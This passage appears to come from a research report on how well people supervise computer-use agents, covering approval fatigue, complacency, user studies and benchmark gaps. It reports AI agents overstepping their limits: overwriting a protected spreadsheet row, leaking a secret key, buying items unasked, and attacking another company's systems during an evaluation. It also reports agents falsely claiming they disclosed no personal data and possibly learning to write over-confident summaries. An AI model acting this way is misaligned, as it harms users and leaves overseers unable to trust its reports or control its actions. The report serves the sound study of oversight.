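If nothing else changes, supervision cuts the harm from 300 minutes to 110. But because someone is now watching, the museum lets the agent use its email and social media accounts, and the harm rises to 200. After weeks of routine approvals, the staff stop only half of the harmful actions, and the harm reaches 320 minutes, slightly more than when the agent worked alone in its folder. Either change alone would have left the harm below 300 minutes. With the wider access, the staff would have to stop at least 53% of harmful actions to bring the harm back to 300 minutes.

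A benchmark could easily miss this, because benchmarks normally give the agent the same access with and without a user. The comparison would then be between the last two rows, and it would correctly show that supervision cut the harm by almost half. But the museum would never have let the agent use its accounts unattended, so the right comparison for the museum is with the 300 minutes in the first row.

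The formula counts only harm, so the museum may still be better off if an agent with email access saves the staff hours of work. It also uses average harm, which can hide a small chance of a very large loss.

### What a person can prevent

A person can catch an agent that has drifted away from its goal. Agents aren't good at noticing this themselves. In *OSWorld 2.0*, error recovery and repair made up less than 7% of each model's activity. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Someone who opened the spreadsheet would have had a good chance of noticing the missing row.

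A person can also stop an agent from taking an irreversible step on a guess. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* that one user's agent accidentally ordered two items without telling the user. Another agent clicked the button that stopped a long screen recording, and its user lost all the footage. Asking for approval before every purchase would have prevented the unwanted order. The recording is harder to protect because the agent's software would have had to recognise that this click mattered.

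Some harm is hard to notice even when someone watches the whole run. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent published a code project together with a secret key from one of the project's settings files. Another noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, but still downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. A user might have seen the disk warning but would probably have missed the key. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, files and direct connections to other programs, and much of that work wouldn't be visible on the desktop.

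For contrast, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how unattended agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked the real systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

### What shared control adds

#### Private accounts

When an agent hands the login page to the user, the user can keep the password private, but the agent then works inside the account. One of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed worried that an agent would stay logged in after logging in once. Ending the session after each task would help, but the agent would still have seen everything on the screen during the task. If it sends screenshots to a model in the cloud, it also sends any private message that pops up while it fills in a form.

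Private information can also leak through the agent's choices. Suppose an agent sees a clinic appointment in the user's calendar and later, on a recipe site, opens the section for people with diabetes. The site's operator can guess that the user has diabetes, even though the agent never entered any information about the user.

*AgentTell* (2026) tested browser agents for this kind of leak. After reading about the user's affiliation on one site, agents revealed it on another by choosing the matching route in 90.3% of sessions, even though the user had asked them not to reveal it and the task didn't require them to. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent falsely told the user in its final response that it had disclosed no personal or account information. Users who supervise by reading the final response would therefore often miss the leak.

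#### Misunderstandings between user and agent

The agent may act on a screen that the user has just changed. If the user sorts a subscriber list while the agent is preparing to delete the third name, the agent may remove the wrong person. To prevent this, the software would have to check whose name is in the third row, because checking only the row's position wouldn't detect the change.

An approval can cover more than the user intended. In one version of the airline example from Wu and colleagues, the agent asks for permission to read and change a booking, and the customer agrees to both, but the fare might go up before the agent makes the change. Similarly, the museum's director might approve sending the teaser to staff, and the agent might treat this as permission to send a corrected version to journalists. Limiting each approval to a specific file, specific recipients and a single use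 would prevent this, but the agent would have to ask more often.

The user and the agent may also each rely on the other to check the work. Suppose each would catch 80% of errors by checking carefully, and the errors they miss are independent. Together they would catch 96%. But if the user skims because the agent has supposedly checked, and the agent checks less because the user will review, each might catch only half. Together they would then catch 75%, fewer than either would catch alone by checking carefully.

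Users can also give bad instructions during a run. Someone who only glances at the screen might tell the agent to delete a file that looks like a duplicate but is the only good copy. An agent that gives priority to the newest message, as in DeskCraft, treats a hasty instruction the same way as a careful one.

A few users will intend harm. Software can screen the opening request, but a user could start with an ordinary job, such as tidying the subscriber list, and later ask the agent to send everyone on it a fake invoice. By then, the agent has the list open and can use the email account.

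### What users reported in 2025

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what goes wrong when people use agents for web browsing. They searched Reddit for the names of agents and words such as "mistake" and "fault", went through 1,850 posts, and kept 221 that described or discussed unintended consequences. They then interviewed 14 people with experience of such agents for 30 to 40 minutes each. They sorted the failures by stage:

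| Stage | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The agent misunderstands the request or plans badly | It creates a survey when the user wants a spreadsheet |
| Action | It clicks the wrong thing or can't handle the interface | It opens a chat program instead of the browser |
| Output | It delivers wrong or unsuitable results | It selects flights on the 18th and 27th instead of the 19th and 26th |
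| Feedback | It doesn't recover from errors, or is slow, costly or hard to adjust | It keeps reopening a menu to look for a setting it can't find |

Zhang and colleagues also describe three levels of consequences. The most immediate are failed tasks, frustration, and wasted time and money. One Reddit user reported that an agent took more than two hours to do a three-minute job. The next level is security and privacy, including worries about stored passwords and hidden instructions on websites. The broadest is loss of trust and harm to society.

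The study mixes actual incidents, such as the lost screen recording, with fears, such as the posts about agents erasing a whole disk. The fears matter because they can stop people from using an agent, but only the incidents are evidence of what agents do.

The study also can't show how common these problems are, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They chose posts that described problems and didn't watch anyone use an agent. Newer agents are probably faster and click more accurately. The concerns about logged-in accounts are less likely to be out of date, because a more capable agent still sees the user's private messages.

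#### How users protected themselves

Users had already developed their own precautions, and they suggested others. The middle column applies the formula above to them.

| Precaution | Effect on the risk | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent on a virtual machine or a second device, or limit it to one folder | Lowers a and L by reducing access | More setup, and fewer tasks the agent can do |
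| Write detailed instructions | Lowers a | Takes time |
| Watch the agent and confirm sensitive actions | Raises s | Interrupts the user |
| Cap payments, running time or model usage | Lowers L | May stop a task before it is finished |
| Give the agent blank or invented personal data | Lowers L if data leaks | Fails when a site needs real details |
| Keep sensitive documents away from the agent | Removes those documents from the risk | No help with that work |

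Most of these precautions don't depend on the user catching a mistake. A spending cap works even when nobody is looking at the screen, whereas a confirmation request helps only if the user reads it. The museum instead gave the agent more access and relied on the staff to catch its mistakes.

The interviews also show how hard it is to decide when an agent should ask for confirmation. One software engineer wanted the agent to ask before every sensitive operation but didn't want it to ask constantly. Others complained that repeated confirmations and CAPTCHAs made the agent so slow that they might as well do the task themselves.

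### Does supervision wear out the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at it. In terms of the formula, s falls over time because of the supervision itself. Their argument has four main parts:

- Users have too much to do. They have their own goal to pursue while they also follow the agent's plan, judge its steps and foresee the consequences. The agent produces information faster than they can review it.
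- Approving becomes a habit. After many requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.
- Skills fade. Someone who no longer does the work gets less practice at spotting when it is wrong.
- Training can make the problem worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve confident summaries without checking them, agents may learn to write more confident summaries.

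The point about skills goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation." The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case when it fails. At the museum, an editor who hasn't cut a video in a year might no longer notice that the agent has left the sound slightly out of sync with the picture.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the problem can exist long before a failure reveals it.

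*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking the user about more actions can make a system less safe. Suppose an agent plans 100 actions, five of them harmful. It asks the user about the 20 that look riskiest, which include four of the harmful ones. If the user reads these requests carefully and catches 90% of the harmful actions, they stop 3.6 on average. If the agent asks about all 100 and the user's catch rate falls to 50%, they stop only 2.5.

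Mitchell and colleagues support their case with research on older kinds of automation, coding agents and people writing essays with language models. That research makes the decline in attention plausible, but it doesn't measure people supervising computer-use agents. The effect on training is more speculative, and they present it as a potential feedback loop.

#### The case for better design

One view is that supervision can keep the user in control only if it is well designed. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the user a plan before consequential work begins, explaining actions, and letting the user pause the agent or take over. It also matches supervision to the stakes. Ordinary browsing may need only a log and a check afterwards, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or explicit approval.

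Some companies already build human oversight into their agents. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask a person to approve a step or let them change its details before it goes ahead.

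Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and many of their proposals concern design. For example, an agent could group related changes for review, or ask users to record their own decision before showing them its recommendation. But they argue that better tools aren't enough. An explanation helps only if the user has the attention and knowledge to judge it, and it can make a wrong answer more convincing. So they also recommend breaks, rotating people between jobs, and regular practice without AI.

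They also reject the idea that people will simply adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent carries out a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. Despite this difference, people might still adapt by learning which of an agent's actions need attention, as long as the agent's behaviour doesn't change faster than they can learn it.

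The argument for better design is strongest for approvals. If the agent asks about 20 actions instead of 100, the user has more time for each and less reason to approve without reading. The argument is weaker for skills, because even a perfect approval screen gives the museum's editor no practice in editing video.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. This could help settle the disagreement. The museum could put the blue logo in one video a week and record how often the staff notice. If they caught fewer over the months despite getting only a few well-chosen requests, the result would support Mitchell and colleagues, while a steady rate would support the case for better design. However, such tests also monitor employees, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to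 judge performance.

### Which of these risks benchmarks score

Collaborative benchmarks mostly measure whether the agent asks, listens and finishes the task. They cover few of the risks that come from the user.

| Risk | Coverage in current benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The agent guesses instead of asking | MobileWorld counts questions; DeskCraft and OSWorld 2.0 score the result |
| It takes a protected action without approval | HAS-Bench, for tool calls |
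| It causes harmful side effects | OSWorld 2.0, in separate checks on some tasks |
| It acts on a screen that has changed | OSWorld 2.0, in six tasks where the interface keeps moving |
| It stretches an earlier approval | HAS-Bench compares actions with approvals, but has no tasks specifically about this |
| It reveals private information through its choices | AgentTell, which tests browser agents rather than collaboration |
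| User and agent each rely on the other to check | Not scored separately |
| The user gives a mistaken or harmful instruction mid-run | Not scored separately |
| The user's attention falls over time | Not scored |
| The user widens access because someone is watching | Not scored |

An agent could pass the final-state check in Wang and colleagues' DeskCraft even if it had briefly uploaded a private file to the wrong place. HAS-Bench reports a higher safety rate when a user takes part, but its simulated user never gets tired or gives the agent access to another account.

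*OSGuard* (2026) looks more directly at harm in ordinary computer work. It adds risks to OSWorld tasks in which the user asks for something harmless and achievable, then checks whether the agent completes the task unsafely. It also tests guardrail models, which judge an agent's proposed actions. The guardrail tests can show whether software would stop a dangerous action, but they don't measure whether a busy person would stop it.

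The effect of wider access would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could run the same jobs with the museum's two options, an unattended agent limited to one folder and a supervised agent that can use email, then compare the total harm and the amount of work completed.

Closing most of the other gaps requires a less ideal simulated user. HAS-Bench already varies the user's personality, so it could also include users who change a file without mentioning it, give a mistaken order or approve requests more carelessly as the session goes on. Making that carelessness realistic would mean first measuring it in people.

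## Whether people notice when the agent goes wrong

Four experiments have measured how well people supervise agents by counting how many mistakes or traps they missed. The agent operated a graphical interface in three of the experiments and wrote Python code in the other.

### Websites that mislead

Dark patterns are website designs that steer visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data or an extra item in the shopping cart. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 test sites, each containing one dark pattern, and compared agents alone, people alone and people supervising an agent.

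Working alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each fell for six of the 16 sites. OpenAI's Operator fell for none. It avoided 11 without help and stopped to ask the user on the other five.

The agents seldom recognised a manipulation, even when they avoided it. GPT-4o, for example, avoided an emotional appeal because it chose the first item with a reasonable price. Agents also didn't always act on the problems they noticed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed a duplicate item in the cart and went to the checkout anyway.

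The researchers then recruited 22 people, who did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight. The participants weren't told that the study was about dark patterns. They supervised Operator by watching recordings, so that its behaviour stayed constant. Letting the video continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as refusal. The table averages the published rates at which people avoided the manipulation, with about 11 people per site in each condition.

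| Sites | People alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that Operator avoided by itself | 90% | 98% |
| 5 where Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |
| All 16 | 72% | 85% |

Almost all the failures in supervised runs happened on the five sites where Operator had asked the user. If the recordings match its earlier behaviour, the agent asked at the right moment, and the supervisors then failed to stop the manipulation almost half the time. People did even worse on these sites by themselves, so the agent was passing the decision to someone who often couldn't make it well.

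Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Both declines are small. In one, on a site that wrongly implied that visitors had to register, the rates correspond to 4 of 10 people avoiding the trap alone and 3 of 12 as supervisors.

Much of the benefit came from caution. Participants often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Stopping protected them even if they hadn't identified the trick. But the avoidance rate counts a stopped task as a success, so it doesn't show how often people got the product or subscription they wanted.

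#### What supervision did to attention

Supervisors tended to look only at what the agent was looking at. Four people examined the product it had selected and overlooked manipulative claims about the others. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen people had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Eight described switching between its written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missing some of the actions.

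Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of the tasks they did themselves. The difference is small, and there may have been less to notice when Operator had already chosen a safe route. The interviews are better evidence that participants' attention narrowed when they supervised.

Watching a recording is also an imperfect substitute for supervising a live agent, because participants couldn't take over the browser and had no money or data at risk. Newer agents may avoid more of these traps, but that wouldn't make their supervisors better at answering the agents' questions.

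### Checking finished work

Many users want to leave an agent running and check the result later, using a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) used three studies of 12 people each to test whether traces help people find errors. The participants were all employees of a large technology company, and they worked with either Magentic-UI or recorded runs from it.

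The first study appears to draw on the same sessions as Mozannar and colleagues' user test, in which people ran three tasks at once. Even with a person involved, the results were wrong for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

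#### Three ways to summarise a run

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written explanation linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family would bring no guests to a museum.

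Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the explanation and 65% with the specification. Each display had its own tasks, so some of the difference could be due to easier tasks. Participants also spent longest on the specification, about nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others.

Six people said they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. But a reasonable process isn't much evidence of a correct answer, since an agent can open the right page and still read the wrong row of a table.

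#### Faster, or only more confident?

For the last study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight answers that Magentic-UI had produced with GPT-5, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

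| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching an error, out of 7 | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when missing an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people stopped rejecting correct answers. They caught as many errors as before. They may have caught them faster, although the confidence interval for that effect includes zero. They may also have become more confident about the errors they missed, but the evidence is weak because the interval just excludes zero and there were only 11 misses per display.

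A plausible cause is the green tick beside each requirement. The researchers added these by hand whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met a requirement, even if the claim was false. The ticks therefore made the agent's mistakes more convincing. Ticks based on an independent check might work better.

In everyday use, people may catch fewer errors than these participants did. The participants knew their job was to judge the answers, had about five minutes for each, and could search the web. Many redid the task themselves, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

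### Mistakes that give no warning

A failed run is easy to recognise if the program crashes or the page shows an error. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without such a warning. Participants programmed in Python with a coding agent, so the results don't cover reading screens or clicking, but people supervising computer-use agents also have to judge work that looks finished.

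The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some said they deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention, for instance when they found that a cited article didn't exist.

In the main experiment, 36 people each completed six short tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two, code with a silent defect in two, and code that visibly failed in two. The code with silent defects passed the automatic checks. Participants were told in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functions.

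Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who had fixed the defect were barely more confident, so asking supervisors how sure they are would do little to identify bad approvals.

#### Why checking didn't help

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the compulsory checks. They weren't inattentive in the sense of doing nothing. The published counts show where the 43 missed defects got past them:

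| Where the checking failed | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| No check aimed at a particular requirement | 29 |
| Checked a requirement that the defect didn't affect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

One task required a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. A participant who thought to enter a charge and an equal refund would see within seconds that the balance was above zero and know that something was wrong.

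*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports a similar habit among developers, some of whom treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. The museum's staff might check that the teaser plays from start to finish but not check which logo it ends on.

Programming knowledge seems to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may explain part of this improvement, but the result suggests that supervisors need to learn about the mistakes they missed.

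The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. People fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and only 8% in another task, so benchmark designers couldn't use the overall rate as a general measure of human supervision.

### Supervising while doing something else

In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had thirty participants do a separate task, solving arithmetic problems, while a computer-use agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers made the agent introduce two errors into each 16-entry column.

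In each eight-minute session, participants either did both jobs themselves or used the agent with one of three displays. The first was an ordinary chat window. The second added a small panel with text summaries of the agent's progress. The third, Sidekick, added a screenshot and a colour to that panel and could replay the agent's recent actions with a spoken explanation.

| Condition | Total score | Spreadsheet errors | Switches between tasks |
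|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 115 | Not compared | Not compared |
| Chat | 148 | 2.51 | 13.3 |
| Text panel | 139 | 2.32 | 11.7 |
| Sidekick | 162 | 1.31 | 12.5 |

Sidekick roughly halved spreadsheet errors compared with chat, and people didn't switch to the agent more often, spend significantly longer watching it, or do worse at arithmetic. The gain in total score over chat was less certain (p = 0.079). Unlike in the trace study, a better display helped people correct mistakes.

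The text panel was not clearly better than chat. Some participants were too busy calculating to read it. Its colour never changed, and another participant said this "made it seem everything was fine," so a status display that doesn't change when the agent makes mistakes may be worse than none.

It isn't clear which part of Sidekick helped. Participants praised the colours, but the panel turned yellow only after more than three consecutive failed actions, so it might not have reacted to a single wrong number. The replay may have helped more. Testing the colours and the replay separately would show which did.

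People's attention also depended on the penalty for errors. Participants earned three points for a correct spreadsheet entry and lost 12 for a wrong one. Chang and colleagues chose that penalty after pilot tests in which people overlooked errors with a smaller penalty and avoided using the agent with a larger one. The error counts are useful for comparing displays, but they don't show how closely people would watch an agent in their jobs, where this penalty doesn't apply.

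### Automation complacency

People who work with reliable machines tend to monitor them less. Human-factors researchers, who study how people use equipment such as cockpits and control rooms, call this automation complacency. Dissanayake and colleagues review that research and describe two related problems. One is automation bias, in which people defer to a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves. The other, which Endsley and Kiris studied in 1995, is falling "out of the loop", in which people no longer follow the system's actions well enough to step in.

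The museum could have all three problems. After 50 good videos, the staff might stop opening them (complacency). If they do open one, they might accept the agent's statement that it used the white logo (automation bias). When they notice that the logo is blue, they might not know which project file to correct (out of the loop).

Complacency has causes other than laziness. If one video in 100 has a mistake and each check takes three minutes, the staff spend five hours finding one mistake, so they have good reason to check less. Even someone who keeps checking will find it hard to concentrate on the hundredth video.

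A more reliable agent can therefore leave more mistakes in the finished work. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes a month and the staff catch 80%, so two get through. A new version makes five, but the staff now trust it and catch half, so an average of 2.5 get through.

In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is weak evidence that a single success was enough to make them less watchful, because the second figure comes from six people and the tasks differed.

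*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often but also interrupted them more often. These users may have learned where agents are likely to go wrong and focused their attention there.

Approval records alone can't show whether that is happening. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents' access to files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a careful reader couldn't have made an informed decision.

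### What a perfect simulated user hides

Simulated users in benchmarks generally read every message, reply at once and give the right answer. That makes supervision look more protective than it is. Suppose an agent asks before each of 20 harmful actions. A perfect user stops all 20. Now suppose the user reads 80% of the requests, recognises 54% of the harmful actions in them, and replies in time in 90% of those cases. This user stops about eight:

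20 × 0.80 × 0.54 × 0.90 ≈ 7.8

The 54% is the share of wrong answers that people caught in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, and the other two rates are invented. The result is an illustration rather than a forecast, because recognising a bad action in advance may be easier or harder than finding a wrong answer afterwards.

A perfect user can also make two different agents look equally good. For example, two agents might both ask whether to send the museum's teaser to its subscribers, but one waits for the reply while the other carries on and sends the email ten steps later. Both get the same score if the simulated user always replies immediately, but if the reply took 20 steps, the second agent would send the email before getting an answer.

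A benchmark could vary the user in several ways:

| What changes | What the simulated user does | What this tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Reads fewer requests as they pile up | Whether the agent asks only when it matters |
| View | Sees the agent's summary but not the whole screen | Whether the summary reveals mistakes and doubts |
| Delay | Replies after 10 or 50 steps, or never | Whether the agent waits before an irreversible action |
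| Error | Approves a bad action, rejects a good one or gives a wrong fact | Whether the agent notices that the reply conflicts with the files |

A program should decide when the simulated user lapses, and the language model should only write the reply. If the prompt told the model to act tired, the number of lapses would depend on how the model interpreted tiredness. The program could also fix the lapses in advance so that, for example, every agent's third request goes unread. Each task would still need runs with an attentive user, to separate the effect of the lapses from the task's difficulty.

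#### Scoring the agent and the supervisor

Nobody knows how attentive users are in every workplace, so the benchmark could report results at several levels of attention. An agent whose safety drops sharply when the user misses one request in ten is a poor choice for a busy office.

Developers could also report how much checking an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test called READY in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when working alone. But to reach 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other needed 29.6%.

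A measure of supervision also has to count needless interventions, because a supervisor who refuses everything will never miss a mistake. *ReplayRCA* (2026) counts them in a test where an AI model supervises an agent in a simulated back office. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor either lets the agent proceed or replaces the action, but it can make only one replacement per run. It loses credit both for missing a mistake and for disrupting a run that would have succeeded. The same scoring could be used with human supervisors.

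#### Whether any benchmark does this

*Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer of a coding agent who becomes less reliable as approval requests accumulate, but it assumes this decline rather than measuring it in real reviewers. It also found only moderate agreement when people labelled 125 agent actions by risk (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Even an attentive simulated user therefore shouldn't always give the same verdict on a borderline action.

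HAS-Bench varies its simulated users' personalities, and MemU-Bench's simulated users remember only rough details, but neither variation makes a user overlook a request or answer it too late. The main collaborative benchmarks don't appear to vary how attentive users are or how quickly they respond.

Realistic settings would have to come from experiments with people. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) offers a possible format. Participants supervise an assistant through 18 actions in one simulated day, from sorting email in the morning to finishing travel plans in the evening. Some approve every action, some are asked only when the assistant is unsure, and some set rules beforehand.

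Researchers could plant errors and compare the number people catch in the morning and evening of the simulated day. But the whole day takes about 15 minutes, so to measure what happens after weeks of routine approvals, they would have to follow people who use an agent in their own jobs.
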